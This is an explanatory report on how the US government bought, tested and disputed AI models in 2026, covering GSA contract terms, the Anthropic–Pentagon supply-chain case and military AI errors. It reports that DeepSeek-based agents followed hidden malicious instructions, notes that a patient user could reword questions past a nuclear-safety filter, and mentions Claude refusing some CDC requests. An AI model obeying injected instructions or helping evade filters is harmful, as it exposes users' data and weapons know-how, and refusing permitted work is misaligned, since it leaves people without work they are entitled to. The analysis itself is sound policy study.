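Outside experts had some success in changing the standard contract terms that GSA wrote for language models in 2026. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the supplier's safety policies. GSA had withdrawn that licence by June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported. The final terms took effect on 19 October.

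GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the agency then removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and asked suppliers only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. It also adopted a definition of sensitive usage data much like one that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, had proposed in July. Her reaction to the change on neutrality was "Hallelujah", which Will used in a headline (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

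GSA kept the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. The government may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Suppliers have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or accuracy, and the hypothetical benefits agency would process nearly 800 applications in that time.

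Objections to a particular model had much less effect. In August 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups led by Public Citizen asked OMB to bar Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, from federal use. The coalition cited Grok's false and antisemitic output, including praise for Hitler that July, and argued that it could not meet the president's standard of truthfulness and neutrality. The next month GSA nonetheless announced a OneGov agreement offering Grok to agencies for 42 cents each.

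Companies' objections may explain the difference. Technology companies also disliked the draft contract terms, and GSA needs companies to sign its contracts. The groups that opposed Grok had no such ally, because xAI wanted to sell it.

### Can a failed safety test stop a purchase?

The government also tests whether leading AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its laboratories question a model much as a would-be bomb maker might. They check whether it gives accurate help, for example with enriching uranium or designing a device, that a person could not easily find in a library. AI companies cannot do this well alone, because many of the correct answers are secret and a company would not know whether its model had given one.

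The specialists can also help build a defence. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter, developed with NNSA, that separates dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones about power stations or medicine. In a test on a few hundred artificial prompts, it caught about 95 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Such a filter would probably catch someone who needs dozens of answers, though a patient user could keep rewording a question until it got through.

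The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, examines models for other security risks, largely through voluntary agreements with developers. It also tests models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This difference would matter to a federal agency choosing an agent to handle its email.

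Neither M-25-21 nor M-26-04, which both predate President Trump's executive order on AI security of 2 June 2026, makes a purchase depend on these tests. Under the two memoranda, a poor result from NNSA or CAISI is only advice, but other officials can use it to block a model's use. An authorizing official could refuse to let the DeepSeek agent run on a government network, and GSA's new contract terms would let an agency suspend a model whose developer had ignored a warning.

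A purchasing ban would do more to address CAISI's finding than NNSA's. An agency that avoids an easily hijacked AI agent protects its own data. But if a model can help someone build a weapon, the danger comes from everyone else who can use it, and would remain even if the benefits agency bought a different product. Refusing to buy would pressure the developer only if the government were an important customer, and it isn't one yet when each agency pays $1.

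### The British test is broader

Britain sets a lower threshold for disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government departments since 2024, covers tools that have a "significant influence" on decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The benefits tool would qualify even if a caseworker made every decision. The department would have to publish a record explaining how the tool works, who is responsible for it and what the risks are.

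The standard requires publication but gives no outside expert the power to stop a tool. Departments were also slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025.

British data protection law gives people a right that M-25-21 does not, to ask for a human to reconsider a significant decision that a machine made alone. A decision counts as made by a machine alone unless a person was meaningfully involved. A claimant could therefore argue that a caseworker who signed every recommendation without reading it was not meaningfully involved, but would first need evidence of how the caseworker worked.

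## What happens when a supplier's experts refuse a military use?

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to let the US military use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense then banned Anthropic's products as a security risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted legally, but neither decided whether the company was right about its models.

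### From a contract to a ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded the two uses that later caused the dispute.

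In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's shared AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth extended that demand to all AI suppliers. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft contract language for three months.

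Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but told Amodei to accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

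At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude.

The risk assessment should have been a check on the decision, but the department wrote it after Hegseth had announced the result. The department's own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before such a designation. Instead, Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, one working day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

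Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, so the company challenged him in two courts. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the measures before her while the case continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. At the time, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

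On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, MeriTalk reported.

### Reliability, acceptability and authority

Anthropic's first exclusion was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. According to Lin's order, Amodei based this judgment on the company's training and testing of the model, but the order gives no error rates.

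Suppose, with invented figures, that a model choosing targets mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one once in 100 attempts, while human crews do so once in 150. Anthropic's engineers could help measure the model's error rate, and the armed forces probably know more about the crews' rate. Officials need both rates to decide well whether the model's faster response is worth the extra deaths, but that is a moral and political decision that neither group's expertise can settle.

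The second exclusion was mainly about whether the use was acceptable. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold phone locations, travel records and public posts but lack the staff to combine them into a profile of every resident, which a model could do. Better models would make mass surveillance easier, so they would strengthen this objection even though they would weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons. The company also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

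Hegseth objected mainly to a company making the decision at all. Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. Their disagreement about authority was therefore over whether a supplier may decide in advance which uses it will not sell its product for, a narrower question than Hegseth's public statements suggested.

Anthropic made its technical advice harder to act on by combining it with a moral position. It told the court that giving up the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A Pentagon official could reasonably ask whether any test result would change the company's mind.

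### Why the Pentagon rejected the limits

The government's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but the public has no such power over Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused them of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. People who support Anthropic's two limits might object to a supplier that refused to help defend an ally, or that changed its terms whenever its preferred party lost an election.

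Dependence on a supplier is also more dangerous in war. Suppose enemy jamming cuts the link between a unit and drones that Claude helps to direct. The drones could continue without human approval, but the contract forbids it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. The company may have meant to be flexible, but a commander would have to wait for a supplier's permission during a battle.

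Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the ban that he did not object to that use. But according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the appeals court's opinion describes a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation already under way. Such disputes are likely when governments cannot agree on what "autonomous" means.

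The government also made a technical argument. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company replied that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the department's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then focused on the possibility that Anthropic might hide a change in a future version. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that they told Lin the department cannot evaluate models like physical equipment because they are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". This is a real difficulty, but it applies to every supplier of large models.

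Claude's own refusals are a better reason to worry. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model can refuse a task even if its maker has no access to it. An "all lawful uses" clause would not prevent such refusals, because the contract would not change the model's training. The department would have to find them by testing Claude on the tasks it planned to use the model for.

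### Why Anthropic kept them

In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their unusual cases and typical failures. The department tests each new Claude model itself before using it, but it did not train the model and may not know where to look for weaknesses. Anthropic also argued publicly that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

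The company also claimed the freedom any seller has to set terms. Hegseth had said that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them. If switching were quick, Anthropic's refusal would have constrained the military very little. The six-month transition suggests that it was not quick, which supports the government's argument about dependence. Still, the department knew about the two exclusions when it signed the 2025 agreement, and it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

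Anthropic said it had never tried to supervise operations. It could not see the department's requests to Claude or use technical means to enforce its terms. The monitoring software in the government version recorded risk scores, but the company could not read them and the software could not block anything.

Finally, the company objected that the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had asked what the measures meant for them.

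### What the courts decided

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September.

| Question | Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did Hegseth use? | A procurement law aimed at sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a risk under that law? | No, because the law covers covert sabotage and not open bargaining | Yes, because the department had "ample support" for its conclusion |
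| Did the government punish the company for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did the company get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| What happened to the measures? | Lin struck down the designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | The department may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

After Lin's ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the 2018 act was still in force, so his statement was accurate, though it sounded like defiance of the court. Together, the two rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Civilian agencies may use it, and contractors may use it for unrelated business.

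Lin thought the government's behaviour showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Part of this inference is weak, because a government can consider a product essential but its supplier unreliable. But the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If Michael believed that, it is hard to see why he was still trying to reach a deal on 4 March.

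The appeals court gave Hegseth much more discretion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, and concluded that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier could justify the designation. All AI models are somewhat unpredictable, so on that reasoning the designation would depend heavily on whether officials trusted the supplier.

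Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the 2018 act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Under her reading, the department could drop a supplier that openly refused a use, but could not blacklist it under this law for refusing.

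The courts disagreed about how far the government may go in penalising a company that refuses a military use, and that question is still open. Neither court ruled on whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons or whether AI surveillance of Americans would be acceptable. Neither ordered the department to accept Anthropic's terms, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

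On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

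Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a prediction on. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's August decision.

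### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the government's business to OpenAI. Lin's order does not reproduce the OpenAI contract.

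The phrase "safety layer" suggests a technical limit, though, which works differently from Anthropic's written exclusions. Claude came with several kinds of limits.

| Limit | Commercial Claude | Government Claude before the ban | Effect of an "all lawful uses" clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Steers the model away from harmful behaviour | The order says only that some of the commercial protections also applied | None on a model already trained |
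| Live safeguards | Detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores but cannot intervene | None unless the contract also covers them |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's full list of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, including the two disputed exclusions | Removes restrictions beyond the law |

A supplier could therefore accept "all lawful uses" and still deliver a model that blocks some lawful requests. For a commander, that might be worse than Anthropic's arrangement, because a technical safeguard might block a request without warning, whereas written exclusions are known in advance and cannot stop the software. If OpenAI's layer can intervene, it could cause the kind of failure that worried the appeals court. Otherwise, it depends on the department's cooperation, as Anthropic's terms did.

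A company's signature is also little evidence of what its engineers think. Employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology. Hegseth's remark about the other suppliers is therefore weak evidence that the disputed uses are safe. Since the ban, those companies have also had a strong commercial reason to keep any doubts private.

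### Should technical advice be a contract term?

A contract term has more force than ordinary advice because the government must accept a supplier's terms, negotiate different ones or buy something else. It also applies before the system goes into use, when a warning can do the most good.

But Anthropic's terms were difficult to enforce. If an intelligence analyst had used Claude to profile thousands of Americans, the company would probably have found out only through a leak, an audit or a lawsuit. The terms also covered only Anthropic's models. If the department replaced Claude with another supplier's model that made the same targeting errors, the exclusion would no longer apply. Because the two sides negotiated in private, Congress might never have heard about the technical warnings if the talks had gone smoothly.

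The January strategy and NSPM-11 now largely rule out such terms for military suppliers. If officials still want suppliers' technical knowledge, they need another way to get it. They could require each supplier to state in writing which uses it has not tested, which ones its model performs badly, and what the test results were. Independent testers would check the statement. The department could still go ahead, but a named senior official would have to send Congress an explanation.

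Aircraft makers already do something similar when they specify safe speeds and loads. An air force may exceed those limits in an emergency, but it does so knowingly. Under such a rule, Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons would have led to a test instead of an ultimatum. The rule would need to be in a statute, because the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could waive a rule that existed only in policy. It would also require testers, whose numbers the department has been cutting.

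Written test results would not settle the surveillance dispute, because a model that works perfectly may still give the government a power it should not have. Congress is better placed than a supplier to set that limit. A law would bind every agency and apply to every model, and voters could hold the legislators who passed it responsible. But legislation is slow, and Congress might allow a use that a company finds abhorrent, in which case the company could still decline to sell.

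The department would need protection against a supplier withdrawing suddenly, so a contract could require the supplier to keep providing the existing model for six months after either side ended the agreement. Hegseth demanded up to six months of continued service, and Amodei had offered to help with a transition, so the two sides were already fairly close on this point.

The supplier would need protection too. The government should be free to stop buying from a company that refuses a use. But if it can also cut that company off from other customers, suppliers will learn to keep quiet about their models' weaknesses.

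## What has gone wrong when AI was used faster than it was checked?

Two cases from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran dominate the public argument about checking military AI. In one, according to anonymous sources, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. In the other, an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children, but the reported findings do not show that AI caused the error. The first case is good evidence for one particular check. Neither case can show how often AI misleads the armed forces, and no government is known to publish figures on this.

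### The ship and the chatbot

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, broke the story of an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military that spring. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Its author, an analyst at a special operations command, had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

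Armed U.S. troops were preparing to board a Chinese ship, and military aircraft were already flying, when officials looked more closely at the report behind the operation. They discovered that its central claim came from a chatbot and called off the operation. The ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

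| Step | Recommended check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Test it on this kind of task first | Not known; sources told CNN there was no single standard for verifying AI output |
| Asking about the cargo | Compare the answer with the original intelligence | The analyst did not notice the error |
| Writing the report | Tell readers that AI contributed | Officials apparently learned this only when they investigated |
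| Circulating the report | Confirm the claim from a separate source | Forces began preparing without a confirmation that exposed the error |
| Preparing to board | Re-examine the intelligence | Officials found the error and stopped the operation |

President Biden's 2024 framework, still in force that spring, already had a rule about the third step, which required a warning on intelligence reports based solely on AI output. Either nobody applied the rule, or the report was not based "solely" on AI because the analyst had contributed to it. Since President Trump almost certainly rescinded the framework in June, an analyst who did the same today might not be breaking any public rule.

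The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers who receive hundreds of reports can't check each one, so they take the format as a sign that the writer followed the usual procedure. That sign was fairly reliable when a polished report took hours of work with the sources, but it is much less reliable when software can do the polishing in seconds.

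Ornedo (2026) writes in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or made by the government. Either way, it was probably running on a government network, since it drew on classified intelligence. If so, it would have needed an authorization to operate, but an official could have granted one without asking whether the chatbot could identify a ship's cargo.

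The last check worked, but the reason officials looked again is not in the public accounts. They may have been following a standard review that precedes every boarding, in which case the system caught the error as intended, though late. Or one officer may have become suspicious, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, and a different officer might have missed the error.

### How far to trust the account

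Four people familiar with the episode described the plan to intercept the ship, according to CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said armed troops were preparing to board. One of those two and a third person said planes were in the air. The phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" both come from a single source.

Four sources are better than one, but all four may have learned of the episode from the same briefing. Later articles in other outlets repeat CNN's account, so they don't confirm it.

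Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which directs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond. A defence official later told the Daily Beast, Ornedo's outlet, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", which it would presumably say whether or not the story was true.

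It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up, while CNN says more mildly that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. If the manifest listed goods with no nuclear use, such as toys, the chatbot invented a weapons programme. But a tired human analyst might have drawn the same conclusion from a list of pumps and valves that a uranium plant could also use.

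American intelligence made a very similar mistake in 1993, without a chatbot. US officials said that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous than that inspection, so the source who spoke of war may have been right, but that is one person's judgement about something that didn't happen.

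### The school in Minab

The strike on the school certainly happened, and investigators have examined it. The uncertainty is about what AI had to do with it.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation into the late-February strike. Investigators found two central failures. The military had missed an intelligence analyst's note saying the site was a school, and its systems did not share information with each other. Earlier reports had described the war as the first in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets.

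Both failures could have happened without AI, so these facts do not establish that AI picked the school. Planners have long overlooked notes and worked from bad records, and such an error led to the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade. The military was using Anthropic's Claude in the Iran campaign, but that does not show that Claude or any other model helped choose this target.

At least three explanations fit the reported findings. Software may have proposed the site from old data because it had no access to the note. Planners may have listed the site themselves, perhaps years earlier, and AI may then have processed the list so quickly that nobody rechecked the site. Or AI may have had no role in this strike, though it was used for others. Investigators could use the targeting systems' records to distinguish between these explanations, since the records should show who or what added the site,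 what data the software could read, and when a person last looked at the evidence.

The three explanations call for different remedies. If software proposed the school as a target, the military should test what such software does when its data are out of date. If AI only sped up the list, the military needs more reviewers or a slower pace. If AI had no role, restricting it would not have saved the children, but using more of it might have. The Decoder points out that AI is supposed to close the gaps the investigation exposed. A search tool connected to every database could have found the analyst's note in seconds. But when one record describes a military site and another a school, the tool would also have to show the conflict to a person, and a language model asked for a short summary might instead pick one of the records.

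### Approval in two minutes

On 16 September, two days before CNN published its story about the ship, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. They reasoned that as AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, people have less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned both about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves and about tools that recommend a target to an officer. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons does not cover those tools.

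Approval can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should, as an example shows, again with made-up numbers. Ten officers work 12-hour shifts and review 300 proposed targets a day, so they have 24 minutes for each. A proper check takes 15 minutes. The command then adopts software that proposes 3,000 targets a day, which leaves the same ten officers less than two and a half minutes for each. A human still approves every strike, so the command still complies with any rule that requires human approval. To keep the 15-minute check, the command would need 63 officers.

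A sensible commander would have some of the 3,000 targets reviewed more closely than others. A radar station alone in the desert needs less scrutiny than a building in a town, so officers could spend more of their time on the hard cases. This helps only if the records correctly show which cases are hard. If the analyst's note never reached the people reviewing the target in Minab, they may well have thought it was an easy case. Experiments on automation bias suggest that trained people reject most bad advice from a machine, but the participants usually had a picture to check the advice against.

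The Pentagon's AI principles already answer the witnesses on paper, by making personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgement. Officials also argue that the United States must not adopt AI more slowly than China, which it might one day have to fight. But making an officer responsible does not give that officer more than two and a half minutes to exercise judgement, and one of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

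Officials have a better case for speed when the enemy forces it. A missile launcher about to fire, for example, may leave no time for a second check. The ship and the school were different. A school doesn't move, so planners can check it before a campaign begins. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so unless this one was close to port, American forces could have followed it for several hours while someone reread the intelligence. In both cases, the haste probably came from the military's own pace, which commanders can change.

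### What the cases can prove

Armed forces also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 2015 an American gunship hit a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Before the strike a dire situation*, which draws on US Central Command's 700-page report, the troops who called for the strike had been fighting for four days and were running out of food, water and radio batteries. They had tried to print maps beforehand, but a broken printer produced only "large magenta blobs".

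In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet after the crew mistook it for a cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports from the Navy's investigation that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The officer who could have ordered the ship to cease fire did not give the order until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a "cascading series of problems" before the shot. People were in the loop throughout, and no one has blamed AI for the accident.

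These accidents weaken the argument that AI created the danger, because a wrong identification, a missing map or a slow order can kill people in any war. But AI could still increase the danger, even if a smaller share of reports contained mistakes, because analysts might write many more reports. If they went from writing 1,000 reports a month, with serious errors in 1 per cent, to writing 3,000, with serious errors in 0.5 per cent, commanders would receive 15 bad reports a month instead of 10.

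The successes are mostly hidden from the public. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in August that faster analysis with AI lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago. He is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in promoting his command's methods. Outsiders cannot count secret missions or secret failures. The Maritime Executive writes that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before the one with the ship. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI helps or harms, and it is not obvious whether they make its record look better or worse than it is.

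A failure that follows ignored advice also doesn't prove that the advice would have prevented it. One recommended check, testing the chatbot in advance, might not have helped the analyst at all, because a tool that is wrong once in 200 questions could pass a reasonable test and still be wrong about this ship. Another, a label saying that AI had contributed, might have led readers to check sooner, but readers might also have learned to skip it, especially if most reports carried it.

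Comparing the chatbot's answer with the original intelligence would very probably have exposed the error before the report went out, because officials later found it by examining the report more closely. If CNN's account is accurate, this is about the firmest conclusion the episode supports. The check would also have taken little effort compared with sending up aircraft.

The reported findings on Minab support connecting the databases and making sure someone reads the notes in them, but do not yet support any conclusion about testing AI models.

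The cases also don't show that the push for speed caused the errors. A connection is plausible, because CNN's sources said that Defense Secretary Hegseth had encouraged AI in almost every part of the military, and his January 2026 strategy came only a few months before the false report. But analysts had chatbots before January, and the analyst in this case might have asked the same question under the old rules. It would help to know whether the command had skipped or shortened a review of the tool because of the strategy.

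### Counting the errors

Investigations of the two cases would answer some of this. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior senators have demanded inquiries into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations. They warned that unreliable data and AI-generated falsehoods could lead to lethal mistakes. But even excellent inquiries into both cases would not show how often such failures occur.

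To find one, the military would have to know how many reports its analysts write with AI and how many without. It could then take a random sample of each kind and have experienced analysts check the reports against the original intelligence, without being told which were which. If the true rates of serious error were 1 per cent without AI and 2 per cent with it, they would need to check about 2,300 reports of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of work, but feasible for a military whose commands each receive hundreds of reports a night. The two samples should cover similar subjects, because analysts may use AI only for the easiest or hardest questions.

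For each serious error and near miss, the military would also need to record which tool the analyst used, what the tool got wrong, which checks the command had carried out or waived, who noticed the error and how long that took. Near misses are especially useful because they usually outnumber disasters, and because the people involved survived and can explain what happened.

The best-known public collection of AI incidents would not serve this purpose. It is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and it draws on press reports. One entry, OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), concerns companies that used AI to analyse and publicise the movements of American forces. The monitor classes the case as an incident because AI use had led to actual harm, not just a hypothetical risk. By that test, a boarding that officials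 stopped in time might count only as a hazard. The monitor relies on AI summaries of news articles, so it would have missed the Chinese ship if four people had not talked to CNN. It also cannot show how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

Suppliers cannot fill the gap. According to Schuler, Anthropic disclosed in September that an Iran-linked user had used Claude to gather targeting data on US Navy ships. The company could detect that misuse, but it could not see what the Defense Department asked Claude to do. The Trump administration's AI task force has told laboratories to report incidents, but they would struggle to detect incidents in any military system they cannot monitor. Congress requires the Pentagon to report waivers of its autonomous weapons directive, but the directive would not have covered a chatbot that reads manifests.

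A government may already keep such a register in secret. The US armed forces know how to investigate accidents, as the reports on Kunduz and the Gettysburg show. But if sources are right that commands use different tools and have no common standard for verifying the results, those commands are unlikely to be counting errors the same way.

People would also have to be willing to use a register. An analyst who copied a chatbot's mistake into a report may expect to lose their job for admitting it, and could instead say that they misread the manifest. American civil aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. The Pentagon could give a similar role to an office outside the analyst's chain of command, as long as commanders could not use the reports to punish honest mistakes.

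## When is a government justified in overruling its experts?

Officials would still have to decide when to go ahead against expert advice even if they had good records of past failures. They are usually entitled to reject their experts' view of how much risk is acceptable, but they need better evidence, not just authority, to reject the experts' estimate of how large the risk is.

### Facts and acceptable risk

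If testers report that a warning tool falsely reports a missile in one summary out of 500, other testers can check that factual claim. If they add that this is too many, they are making a judgement that depends on what the tool is for, what else could do the job and who would suffer from a mistake. The testers know more than a minister about the error rate, but they have no special authority over how much risk the public should have to accept. When the British and Dutch governments narrowed advice about military AI, they were mostly rejecting the limits their advisers recommended rather than the advisers' factual claims.

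Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, describes four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. An issue advocate argues for one course of action, while an honest broker sets out several and explains what would probably follow from each. Pielke accepts all four roles but warns against experts who present a political preference as if the science required it. A tester who dislikes military AI might do this by reporting that a tool "is not ready" without saying what standard it failed.

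Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the committees that advise American regulators on chemicals and drugs. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she argues that advisers and officials cannot separate science cleanly from policy. Advisers must often judge incomplete evidence, and how much evidence to demand is partly a policy choice. She found that committees often did better when they negotiated the boundary between science and policy with the agency than when either side insisted on a strict division.

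The warning tool has the same problem. If it leaves out the words "no radar has confirmed this", the testers have to decide whether that counts as a failure. They might report 12 failures in 1,000 trials if they count it and two if they don't. Both numbers are accurate, so an official who wants to accept the facts but judge the risk himself has to ask what the testers counted first.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

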